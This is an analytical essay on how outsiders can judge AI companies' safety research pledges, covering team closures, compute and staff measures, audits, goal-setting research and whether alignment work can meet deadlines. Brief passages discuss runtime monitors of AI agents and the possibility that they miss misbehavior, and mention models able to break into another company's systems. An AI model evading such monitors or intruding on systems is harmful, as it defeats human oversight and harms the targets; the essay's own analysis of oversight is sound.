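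If a company has abandoned its pledge, a few months after it closes the safety team the researchers will have moved to product work or left, their projects will have stopped without a replacement, and nobody at the company will be able to say who is responsible for the pledge. An observer should give any new group time to settle in before judging, because even a well-run reorganisation interrupts research. Six months of silence after a closure means little for a difficult project, but two years without staff, results or an explanation would be strong evidence that the company had given up.

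An open team doesn't prove that a company is keeping its pledge. The seven people left on Microsoft's ethics team said they were too few to carry out their plans, and people familiar with the Superalignment team's work said it was short of computing power before it closed. In the first table, an open team lowers the chance of abandonment from 30% to 11%, but that assumes companies don't keep teams open for show. If critics treated every closure as a broken promise, a company that had lost interest could avoid the accusation by keeping a nominal team of three.

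## Measuring the work behind a safety research pledge

A company may keep its safety team open but do very little safety research, so outsiders need to measure the work itself to judge an effort pledge. The obvious measures are money, compute, staff, publications and safeguards in use. Some are much easier to see than others, and a company could inflate any of them.

| Measure | Who can see it | What it misses | How a company could inflate it |
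|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The company and its accountants | Whether the money bought useful work | Charge product testing or legal reviews to the safety budget |
| Compute | The company and any assessors it lets in | Research that needs few chips, such as theory | Count training runs that also make models more capable |
| Staff | Employees; outsiders get hints from job adverts and authors' names | How much of their time people spend on safety | Give product engineers a safety title |
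| Publications | Anyone | Research the company keeps private | Split one study into several papers |
| Safeguards in use | The company; outsiders can test some of them | Research that has not reached a product | Count every filter and automatic warning |

Companies that say they invest in safety often leave out the amount. When the Brennan Center asked signatories about the White House commitments, Schrantz replied in January 2025 that Amazon continued "to invest in AI safety and security", without giving a figure. Google cited $10 million for a fund that supports independent safety researchers. But it had set up the fund with philanthropic partners and the other founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and it gave only the total. If each of the forum's four founding companies reported the same $10 million, a reader could mistakenly count it as $40 million.

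Estimates of safety staff sometimes come from former employees. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, estimated that about 16 AGI safety researchers remained there. Another insider could have defined the group differently and counted 10 or 60.

Anyone can count a company's publications without its help, but the count depends on openness as well as effort. A company that keeps its results private, perhaps because they would help attackers, looks idle. A simple count also gives a three-year project the same weight as a two-week one.

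### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, and answered each one for all sixteen signatories, using only evidence that the public could check. Where a question concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship as of 31 December 2024.

Two of the four authors separately answered all 480 questions, giving a source and a quotation for each answer. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four then settled the other 117 by discussion. Random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, so the actual rate was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording and to differences in how much detail companies publish.

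The preprint, which contains the detailed scores, gives an average of 53%, while the version published in October 2025 gives 52%. In the preprint, OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed after all the others, scored lowest with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

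These averages depend on weighting and on individual scores. If each commitment counts equally, instead of each question, the preprint's overall average falls from 53% to 49%. According to the preprint's text, no company received full marks for protecting model weights, but its table of scores lists Palantir at 100%. Changing that score to zero would lower the average for that commitment from 23% to 17%.

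Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-made content, and fourteen got full marks. But Wang and colleagues gave eight of those fourteen all four points by default, because those companies' main models do not make images or audio. The eight companies whose main models do averaged about 84%, including a zero for Apple.

The default points also raise the overall scores. Cohere, whose flagship models produce neither images nor audio, scored 13 out of 30, or 43%. Without the four default points, it would have scored 9 out of 26, or 35%.

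The seventh commitment includes a promise to advance AI safety research. A company earned the point if it produced safety research or built tools for safeguards and safety tests. Twelve of the sixteen companies earned it, and Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Stability AI did not. The point does not depend on how much research a company did, so a company with hundreds of safety researchers gets the same credit as one with a handful of papers.

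Far fewer companies met the standard for empowering their trust and safety teams. A company had to name such a team and show publicly that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so. Google's team reviews products before launch, and Inflection had authorised its team to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic failed despite having the two highest overall scores. Their teams may have been weak, or the companies may have published too little about them.

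Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if a company also did things that worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. This is a reasonable way to score vague text consistently, but it allows a company to pass without fully keeping its promise.

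OpenAI, for example, passed all three questions on red-teaming. But in July 2024 Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. The scores may concern a later model, but a yes-or-no question would not distinguish a week of testing from six months.

Wang and colleagues question "whether such high-level commitments are meaningful" because the promises in the seventh commitment are so broad, and they recommend more precise wording in future. Their doubt is justified in that nobody can say how much research would be enough. But a signatory that did no safety research at all would still be breaking the promise.

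### What counts as safety research

Measuring safety research requires deciding what counts as safety research. Wang and colleagues gave Apple its point partly because of a paper about making language models less toxic. They denied Adobe the point, citing a survey of bias and fairness in language models, because they did not count fairness research as safety research. Both decisions are defensible, but a slightly different definition would have reversed one of them.

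Work that makes a model both safer and more capable creates a bigger problem. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do something its user did not want, and also makes it a better product. OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists, among the reasons for building it, that it could also do safety or alignment research. If a company counted the whole project as safety research, it could use one of its largest capability programmes to fulfil a safety pledge.

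In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to check whether companies have moved compute away from making AI more capable. Their strict rule counts any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give and that many cases are borderline. They also warn that a company could misclassify its work without deliberately lying, which seems likely if employees know which label their managers prefer.

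Suppose a company uses 5% of its research compute on work that improves only safety, 15% on work that improves both safety and capabilities, and 80% on work that improves only capabilities. Its safety share is 5% if it counts only the first category and 20% if it also counts the second. By changing what it counts between two annual reports, the company could announce a fourfold increase without doing any more safety research.

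The strict rule leaves less room for this kind of exaggeration, but it is unfair to a company that does its best safety work as part of ordinary training. The choice of rule matters less for judging a pledge over time than whether the company uses the same one every year.

### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed how much of its compute went to safety research, one of the three measurements in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety research. The report puts the share at about 12% for research and development carried out by AI itself.

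Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because they exclude work that improved both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers. It also noted that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a 6% share of compute can understate the share of effort. For example, a team that studies small models could include a tenth of a company's researchers but use a hundredth of its chips.

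Compute still has an advantage over the other internal measures. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A computer can automatically log which job ran on which chip and for how long, but someone has to decide whether the job was safety research.

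Compute may also become a more useful measure than headcount as AI does more of the research. According to IT之家, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If AI agents also take over safety experiments, a company could halve its safety staff without halving the work. Anyone tracking headcount would then see a severe cut, even though the compute used for safety might not have fallen.

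Anthropic also published figures about safeguards in use. It examined more than a billion decisions that AI agents made in August 2026 and found that a real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. A separate system checks transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, and human reviewers look at roughly the 50 most urgent. These figures are good evidence that the monitors are running, but they don't show how well the monitors work, since a low block rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most misbehavior.

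Spending on safeguards is also a poor measure of research. Constantin reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra compute its new monitoring uses, so the company is paying for this safety measure itself. But running a monitor is not research. A classifier that screens customers' requests will also use more compute whenever the company gets more customers, even if nobody improves the classifier.

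### Who can check the figures

Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes and acknowledges that comparing companies would require a common method and independent verification. It plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to what its internal risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would monitor figures such as these, verify safety practices and report incidents.

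An evaluator with good access may still be unable to publish much of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the nonprofit examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

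METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. An auditor of safety compute might work under similar terms. Readers would have to trust the auditor's conclusion, but that is still better than having to trust the company's.

Audits also have a margin of error. Dean and Larsen argue that additional checks could limit the error in compute disclosures to about 6%, even if a company had strong reasons to cheat. That is accurate enough to detect the slowdown in their main example, which cuts capabilities work from 66% of compute to 20%. But safety research may take only 4% or 6% of a company's compute, so an error of six percentage points could be as large as the whole amount.

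### When spending rises but its share falls

Suppose a developer promises to invest in safety research, and that year it spends $200 million of its $2 billion total on it. Three years later, its safety spending has risen to $300 million and its total spending to $6 billion. The company can truthfully announce a 50% increase in safety spending, even though a critic would be correct that safety's share of the total has halved, from 10% to 5%.

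The figure that matters depends on the pledge's wording. As in Rowan's case, a promise to "invest in" or "advance" safety research is mainly about the amount of work, while a promise to prioritize safety is about how the company treats safety compared with its other work.

Under the seventh commitment, the White House signatories promised to give priority to research on societal risks and, more generally, to advance AI safety research. A falling share of spending is some evidence that a company has not given priority to research on societal risks, at least if the spending measured includes that research, but on its own it is little evidence that the company has failed to advance safety research.

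The amount can be misleading too, because the same money buys fewer researchers when pay rises but often buys more computing as chips improve.

Real companies have grown much faster than the one in this example. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic would spend close to $40 billion a year, about 90 times the 2023 total.

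If Anthropic's spending on safety compute had grown tenfold over the same period, its share of the total would still have fallen by almost nine-tenths. It would be strange to say that the company had failed to invest in safety after such an increase, but people worried about the 90-fold increase in its other compute spending would have good reason not to feel reassured.

A company can also choose which total to use. Dean and Larsen give an invented disclosure in which 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research and 4% to classifiers that look for misuse. The remaining 28% serves customers or sits idle. If all of the "other research" is safety research, the company could report any of these shares:

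| What the company counts as safety | What it divides by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research | All compute | 4% |
| Research | All research compute | 6% |
| Research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Research and classifiers | Research and classifier compute | 11% |

Anthropic's 6% is a share of its research and development compute, so it would be lower as a share of the company's total compute. The 20% that OpenAI promised was a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the two figures are not comparable.

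A single week's figure may also be unrepresentative. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning (a kind of training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. In the invented disclosure above, halving capabilities research for two weeks would raise safety's share of research compute from 6% to 11%, even with no extra safety research.

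A rising share also doesn't show where the extra compute came from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety's share of all compute could double whether the developer takes the extra compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them and gives safety researchers more time to learn.

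### What the figures prove without a baseline

If an auditor confirmed Anthropic's figure of 6%, that would show the company was doing safety research in July 2026, but not whether it was doing as much as it had promised three years earlier, because the White House commitment specified no amount. Without a comparable figure from before the pledge, the public also could not tell whether the share had risen or fallen.

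| Evidence | What it can show about a promise to invest in safety research |
|---|---|
| One figure well above zero | The company has not completely stopped the work |
| One figure at or near zero | The company has probably breached the promise, unless it has a good explanation |
| A much lower figure than before the pledge | The company needs to explain the cut, and may have breached the promise |
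| A higher figure than before the pledge | The company has probably kept the promise, though it might have done the work anyway |
| One figure and a promised amount | Whether the company has reached that amount |

The second row requires an actual figure. Four signatories did not get Wang and colleagues' point for advancing safety research, but the scoring relied on public evidence, so their actual spending may have been above zero.

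A baseline also helps show whether the pledge changed anything. If a company was already doing a lot of safety research when it signed and carried on as before, the pledge may have achieved nothing. That is a fair criticism of the pledge as a policy, but the company has breached it only if the wording required an increase.

Outsiders cannot reconstruct a company's compute use or safety budget from early 2023 without its records. Publications are different because they have dates. Anyone can go back and count the safety papers a company published before its pledge, using the same definition of safety research for every year. The authors' names also give a rough idea of how many people were doing the work. The results for an invented company might look like this:

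| Period | Safety papers | Different authors | Papers on other AI subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the pledge | 12 | 40 | 100 |
| First year after | 15 | 45 | 110 |
| Second year after | 6 | 18 | 130 |
| Third year after | 4 | 11 | 150 |

The last row alone shows that the company still did some safety research. Between the first row and the last, its output of safety papers fell by two-thirds and the number of authors by almost three-quarters. The increase in the first year is weak evidence of the pledge's effect, because researchers may have started much of that work before the company signed.

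The last column shows that the company's papers on other subjects rose by half, so a general decision to publish less for commercial reasons is an unlikely explanation for the fall. The company might have a particular reason to keep safety results private, or its researchers might have moved to a few larger projects. The numbers don't rule out either explanation, but they are reason enough to ask the company for figures on staff and compute from before the pledge and for each year since.

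## Whether specific goals get more done than "do your best"

Without a target or a baseline, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept a promise to invest in safety research. The lack of a target may also affect how much research gets done. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham have argued for decades that people achieve more when given a specific, hard goal than when told to do their best. A promise to "advance AI safety research" is close to a "do your best" goal.

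### The evidence for specific goals

*The ‘Practical Significance’ of Locke’s Theory of Goal Setting* (Latham and Baldes, 1981) reports a well-known test from the 1970s, which followed 36 trucks at six logging operations for 12 months. When crews were just trying their best, they loaded the trucks to about 60% of the legal net weight. The company then gave them a target of 94%, according to *The Practical Significance of Lockes Theory of Goal Setting* (2023), a later summary of the study. Loads increased immediately and eventually reached about 90%. By the company's accounting, the same increase would have cost a quarter of a million dollars without the goal. There was no comparison group, so something else that changed that month could explain the increase, though that would be a large coincidence.

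*Goal Setting and Task Performance* (Locke, Shaw and colleagues, 1980) reviewed the research published since 1968. Specific, challenging goals improved performance at least partly in 90% of the studies. In all 24 field experiments, people with such goals either outperformed people trying to do their best or beat their own earlier results. The tasks included dieting, clerical work and entering data on punched cards. Two of the reviewers, Locke and Latham, were reviewing their own theory, though other researchers had run many of the experiments.

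Counting favourable studies doesn't show how large the benefit is, so researchers use an effect size. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Suppose typists told to do their best finish 50 letters a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If typists with a specific goal average 55, the effect size is 0.5.

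In a 2002 review, Locke and Latham reported effect sizes between 0.42 and 0.80 from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Effects of that size mean the average person with a specific, hard goal does better than about two-thirds to nearly four-fifths of people trying their best. *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017), a meta-analysis of 141 papers on many kinds of behaviour, found a smaller average effect of 0.34. It tested whether setting a goal helps at all, which is a somewhat different question, but 0.34 is probably a safer guess for what to expect outside a laboratory.

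### Why a target helps

Locke and colleagues think goals work by directing people's attention, getting them to work harder and for longer, and prompting them to look for better methods. For example, a logging crew with a 94% target has a reason to find a way to load another log.

A crew that is only doing its best may be satisfied with 60%, because it has no reason to think its best is any higher. Another crew might not be satisfied until it reached 80%, and both could honestly say they had done their best. Likewise, the head of a company's safety team could regard either one good paper a year or five as the team's best, and nothing in a promise to "advance" research would show either view to be wrong.

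A deadline is also a kind of goal. In an experiment that Locke and colleagues describe, people worked faster when they had less time. It is less clear whether this applies to research. A 1972 study found that scientists and engineers under more time pressure performed better, but a 1971 study of a similar group found that performance was related to pressure over quality and money, not time. Neither study was an experiment, so the 1972 result may have arisen because managers gave the most urgent work to their best researchers.

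### When goals work

People have to accept a goal for it to work. As Locke and colleagues put it, "an assigned goal which is rejected can hardly regulate performance". They also need feedback. In three experiments, including one on saving energy, people with hard goals did better than people with easy ones only if they could see how they were doing. Money and a supportive manager help too.

Ability limits how much a hard goal can help. In one experiment with anagrams, people with a hard goal did no better than people with a moderate one. No group reached even the moderate goal on average, so the hard one may have been out of reach. Goals also tend to help less on complex tasks than on simple ones, which makes this research harder to apply to AI safety.

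### The air traffic control experiments

The best-known evidence on complex tasks comes from Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman, who ran three experiments in which 1,010 US Air Force trainees landed planes in a computer simulation in ten-minute rounds. They described this line of work in a report for the Air Force, *Ability/Motivation Interactions in Complex Skill* (1988), and published the evidence in a journal in 1989.

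The trainees had to follow six rules, including limits on which planes could use a short runway in which weather. They earned 50 points for each landing, and lost 10 for breaking a rule and 100 for a crash. Some had a target score for three of the rounds, and the others were told to do their best.

| What trainees did before receiving the goal | Target score per round | Planes landed, compared with do-your-best trainees |
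|---|---|---|
| One round of the simulation | 1,900 | No overall difference |
| Four rounds of the simulation | 2,200 | Greater improvement |
| About 40 minutes learning the rules | 2,200 | More |
| About 40 minutes practising keystrokes | 2,200 | Fewer |

Kanfer and Ackerman explain the results by the limits of attention. Tracking progress towards a goal takes attention, which beginners can't spare while they are still working out the rules. Once they know the rules, they have attention to spare and can put the extra effort to use. In the third experiment (the last two rows of the table), both the harm and the benefit were greater for trainees with lower scores on the military's aptitude tests.

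The results of this work are mixed, though people often cite it as proof that goals hurt learners. An early goal made no overall difference in the first experiment, and in the third it helped the trainees who had studied the rules.

A less famous result from the third experiment may matter more for safety. Trainees with a goal broke the rules about 12.3 times on average, compared with 10.8 for the others, even though they lost points for each violation. With both kinds of training combined, they landed no more planes than the others. They also remembered slightly fewer of the rules afterwards.

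Locke and Latham recommend learning goals for complex tasks. A learning goal is to find a certain number of methods or strategies, whereas a performance goal is to reach a certain result. In a 2004 experiment by Gerard Seijts, Latham and colleagues, students ran a simulated mobile phone company. Students who had to find a set number of strategies won a larger market share than students who had a market share target.

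On some problems, even experienced safety researchers don't yet know which methods work. A team that has to raise its score on a test for hidden abilities may settle on the first method that works on the test. It is more likely to learn something if it has to try five methods and report how each one fails, and its managers can still check whether it did the work.

### The case against targets

In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) compare goal setting to a prescription drug that managers hand out as though it had no side effects. They accept that specific, hard goals improve performance on what is measured, but they are concerned about the effects on everything else.

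In one experiment they cite, students proofread a paragraph containing errors of grammar and content. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those given an explicit goal of correcting one kind. In another experiment, people choosing stocks had hard goals for both quantity and quality, and they sacrificed quality.

Goals can also encourage cheating. A 2004 experiment by three researchers, two of whom also wrote *Goals Gone Wild*, found that people were more likely to lie about their results if they had a specific, challenging goal, especially if they had narrowly missed it. Other experiments found that such goals lead people to take more risks.

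The paper includes evidence from companies. In the early 1990s, Sears required its car repair staff to bring in $147 an hour, so they overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Ford wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and was ready for 1970. Managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had done, and the resulting car, the Pinto, could catch fire when hit from behind.

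In the title of their response, Locke and Latham asked whether the critics had "abandoned good scholarship". According to CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild*, they accused the critics of relying too much on anecdotes and told them to stop acting like "reporters with an axe to grind". They accepted the cheating experiment but asked whether its result was typical, and noted that they had been among the first to warn about the dangers of goals.

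The critics replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) that the result was not typical because few experiments on goals give people a chance to cheat. Latham and Locke then answered again in *Science and Ethics* (2009).

Locke and Latham are right that stories about Sears and Ford can't show how often goals do harm, since many companies have both sales targets and honest mechanics. But the critics have the stronger argument about cheating, because an experiment that makes cheating impossible can't measure how common it is. The critics expect goals to do the most harm where cheating is possible and monitoring is difficult. Safety pledges fit that description, since a company could meet a target for safety's share of its compute just by relabelling projects.

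### From people to companies

In nearly all of these experiments, the person with the goal also did the task. With a public pledge, an executive may announce the goal, someone else may control the budget, and the researchers doing the work may have little say over either.

Specific, difficult goals seem to improve group performance. Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends (2011), in *The Effect of Goal Setting on Group Performance*, found an effect size of 0.80 for such goals compared with vague ones. But a small group that shares one task is very different from a company with thousands of employees and several competing aims.

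OpenAI's compute pledge included a number, but the researchers who wanted the compute did not control it, and if Mira Murati really called the pledge unrealistic, at least one senior manager had not accepted the goal. Psychologists would not expect even a specific goal to have much effect under those conditions.

Companies may also meet a target at the expense of something less visible. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a 2005 study which found that firms that often issued quarterly earnings reports were more likely to meet analysts' expectations but tended to invest less in research and development. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to worry about having AI companies report on safety research every three months.

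Voluntary environmental programmes are a closer comparison, because companies join them publicly and face no legal penalty for failing. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency started the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Total releases had halved by 1994, a year early.

It is much less certain that the programme caused the drop. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) found that the programme had reduced releases in the chemical industry. *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) left out two of the 17 chemicals because the law was already phasing them out. Without those two, the benefit disappeared in several industries, including the chemical industry.

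The chemical industry also had its own programme, Responsible Care, which asked members to follow general principles and codes of management practice. It set no numerical targets for cutting pollution and, in its early years, had no outside checks or penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that Responsible Care members improved more slowly than chemical companies that had not joined.

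So 33/50, which set numerical targets, may have worked, while Responsible Care, which set none, apparently did not. That fits goal-setting theory, but these are only two programmes, and they differed in other ways, such as 33/50 being run by a government agency and Responsible Care by the industry itself. Researchers could assess both because American law required factories to report their toxic releases every year. Nobody publishes comparable figures for AI safety research.

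Even a good environmental target can be too narrow. Ordóñez and colleagues mention an argument that pollution standards lead companies to focus on meeting the specific standard instead of protecting the environment. For example, a company could meet a target for 17 chemicals by switching to one the target doesn't cover.

### What this means for safety pledges

The evidence gives some support to Anthropic's view that public goals force a company to act, but the support is much stronger for some promises than for others. A promise to test every model before release, or to fill 40 safety jobs by December, resembles the tasks in the experiments because people know how to do it, they can see their progress, and the target is close to what everyone wants.

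A promise to make models safer is different, because nobody has a good measure of the result. A target number of published papers would be specific, but it might lead researchers to avoid difficult problems that could take three years. A do-your-best goal could well produce better research than a badly chosen target. A learning goal might do better than either, but this is partly a guess, because the experiments on learning goals lasted hours and used students.

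None of this shows that a company has breached a vague pledge. If a developer promises to "advance AI safety research" and then runs a large, productive research programme, it has kept its promise, even if the same people would have done more with a specific target. A developer that promises 20 safety papers a year and publishes 20 trivial ones has probably kept its promise too, unless it also promised a certain quality. The complaint is then about what the company promised, and the governments that accepted the wording share the blame.

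## Whether safety research can be promised on a schedule

Adding a date would make a vague safety pledge more specific, but a company cannot honestly choose one for some safety research. It knows roughly how long its existing tests take to run, but nobody knows how long it would take to align superintelligence, because nobody has done it.

### The case against dates

Researchers disagree about which safety projects are worth starting. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed on which of two was better an estimated 53% of the time, close to the roughly 50% expected by chance. After they talked in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only the preferences they felt strongly about. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but others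 were about how well a technique would work. A manager who picks one of these projects therefore can't be confident that it will succeed, whether by a deadline or at all.

Researchers also change their approach as they work. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, reported that the company had found over 30 million "features", or internal patterns that correspond to concepts, in one of its models. He thought even a small model might contain a billion. Anthropic could have made a specific, easily counted promise to find a billion by the end of 2026.

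Anthropic's promising to count features by a deadline would probably have been a mistake. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand models fully, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025. A deadline would have kept researchers on work they no longer considered the most useful, or made Anthropic look unreliable for dropping it.

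Sometimes nobody can say exactly what success in safety research would be. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares alignment with research on making models more capable. Capability researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers most want to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm once released, and they can't safely find out by releasing it. They rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and have to judge how much these prove. Experts can therefore disagree about whether the work is finished, and so about whether a deadline has been met.

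A deadline may tempt a company to declare success too early. Jan Leike described a related danger in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), an interview he gave while co-leading OpenAI's Superalignment team. A company has a model that is probably safe, but a few experts are still worried, and each week of delay costs a fortune. More tests prove inconclusive, and the pressure to release the model grows. A public deadline for the safety work would add to that pressure. Missing it would be embarrassing, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

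### How badly people predict projects

People underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know what to do. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in the 1970s. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students finishing a thesis predicted that they would need 34 days on average, but they took 56. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of only 49 days.

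Large organisations' projects also usually miss their budget, their schedule or both. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies big construction and technology projects, found that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects met both. Most were of familiar kinds, such as railways and dams.

The usual remedy for overly optimistic schedules is to ignore the details of the plan and look at how long similar projects took. A railway company, for example, can look up how long other railways took to build. This works for parts of safety research that developers have done many times, such as building a new test or auditing a model, but not for aligning superintelligence, because no similar project has ever finished.

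Two American projects show how much the type of research affects whether it can meet a deadline. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan, and its leaders declared it complete in April 2003, about two years early. Scientists already had a way to read DNA, knew roughly how many letters the genome contained, and could count how many remained. Also in 2003, the director of the National Cancer Institute set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. Nobody knew how to achieve that, and cancer was still among the leading causes of death when the date passed.

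Even the Human Genome Project was "complete" only by a loose definition. Its sequence covered about 92% of the genome because the methods of the time couldn't read the rest, and scientists didn't fill the gaps until 2022.

### What a company can schedule

A company controls most of the work that might lead to a discovery, though it can't schedule the discovery itself. It can assign staff and compute by a certain date, run an experiment, publish the result, and decide what to do next. For example, a developer that wants a tool to detect when a model is lying can't honestly promise a working one by June, but it can promise to test its three best designs on the same models by then, publish all the results, and decide by August whether to continue. It would keep that promise even if all three designs failed.

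Anthropic has scheduled a decision in this way. One goal in *Previous goals*, its archive of safety goals, was to finish by 1 April 2026 an internal report on how long to keep customers' data, and within six weeks of finishing to either publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't setting one. Anthropic finished the report three days early and announced in May that it would set no new goal, because it didn't think a date would help. This may have disappointed people hoping for a stricter policy, but the company did what it had promised.

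Dates also protect safety work from competition within the company. If the capability teams have a public target for next spring and the safety team has none, managers who are short of chips will probably favour the work with the deadline.

### OpenAI's dates for automated research

OpenAI has set dates for capability research despite the uncertainty. In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) reported on a livestream in which Altman discussed the targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first target. It now aims to reach the second by March 2028.

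OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition has no pass rate, so it's unclear whether a system that completes one such task in ten would qualify. In the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, which is compatible with being an intern, since interns need supervision. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported newer figures from OpenAI in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

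Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticized OpenAI for setting the goal, defining it, taking the measurements and publishing the grade itself. Some of the evidence also measures activity more than success. For example, Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which shows that researchers use the agents heavily but not how good the results are.

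The target was still useful to outsiders because OpenAI had to say in September whether it had succeeded, and it published a definition and data that people could criticise. An undated plan to "advance automated research" would not have required OpenAI to do either.

This weakens the argument that research is too uncertain to schedule, but doesn't defeat it, because capability is easier to measure than alignment. That difference may be shrinking. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so people may argue even more about whether OpenAI has met its 2028 target.

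OpenAI's September post gives a month for the automated researcher but no date for the safety work that should accompany it. The company concedes that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". If OpenAI can reliably schedule only the capability work, it could make that date depend on the safety work. OpenAI does promise to slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough, but the post includes no test for deciding this.

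### Four years to align superintelligence

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and its share of compute in July 2023, it gave the team four years, until July 2027, to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI called this goal "incredibly ambitious" and warned that it was "not guaranteed to succeed".

Given that warning, OpenAI will have missed its goal if it has no solution by July 2027, but that alone won't mean it broke a promise. Readers could still fairly expect a serious attempt and some account of how it went.

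A footnote in the post also gives a success criterion. Solving the problem includes producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. This is better than letting OpenAI judge itself, although the footnote doesn't specify how many people the company has to convince.

Leike gave Filan a rough schedule:

| By about | Where Leike wanted the work to be | What had happened |
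|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | A good idea of which techniques would make an automated alignment researcher trustworthy, with mostly engineering left | OpenAI had closed the team in May 2024 |
| Mid-2026 | The automated alignment researcher mostly finished | OpenAI announced a research intern in September 2026 |
| Mid-2027 | The core problem solved, with the automated researcher's help | Not yet due |

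OpenAI now looks very unlikely to meet its alignment deadline. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues still described aligning superintelligence as an unsolved problem. OpenAI wrote that September that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself while remaining aligned. The 2023 plan also depended on an automated researcher to do much of the work, and OpenAI's target date for building one is now eight months after the alignment deadline.

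Leike had allowed for some delay. He said that if models weren't capable enough to help with alignment research by then, the project might take longer "but for the best reasons", because superintelligence would be further away too. That excuse is weaker now that OpenAI's models can break into another company's systems, which makes alignment more urgent even though the automated researcher isn't ready.

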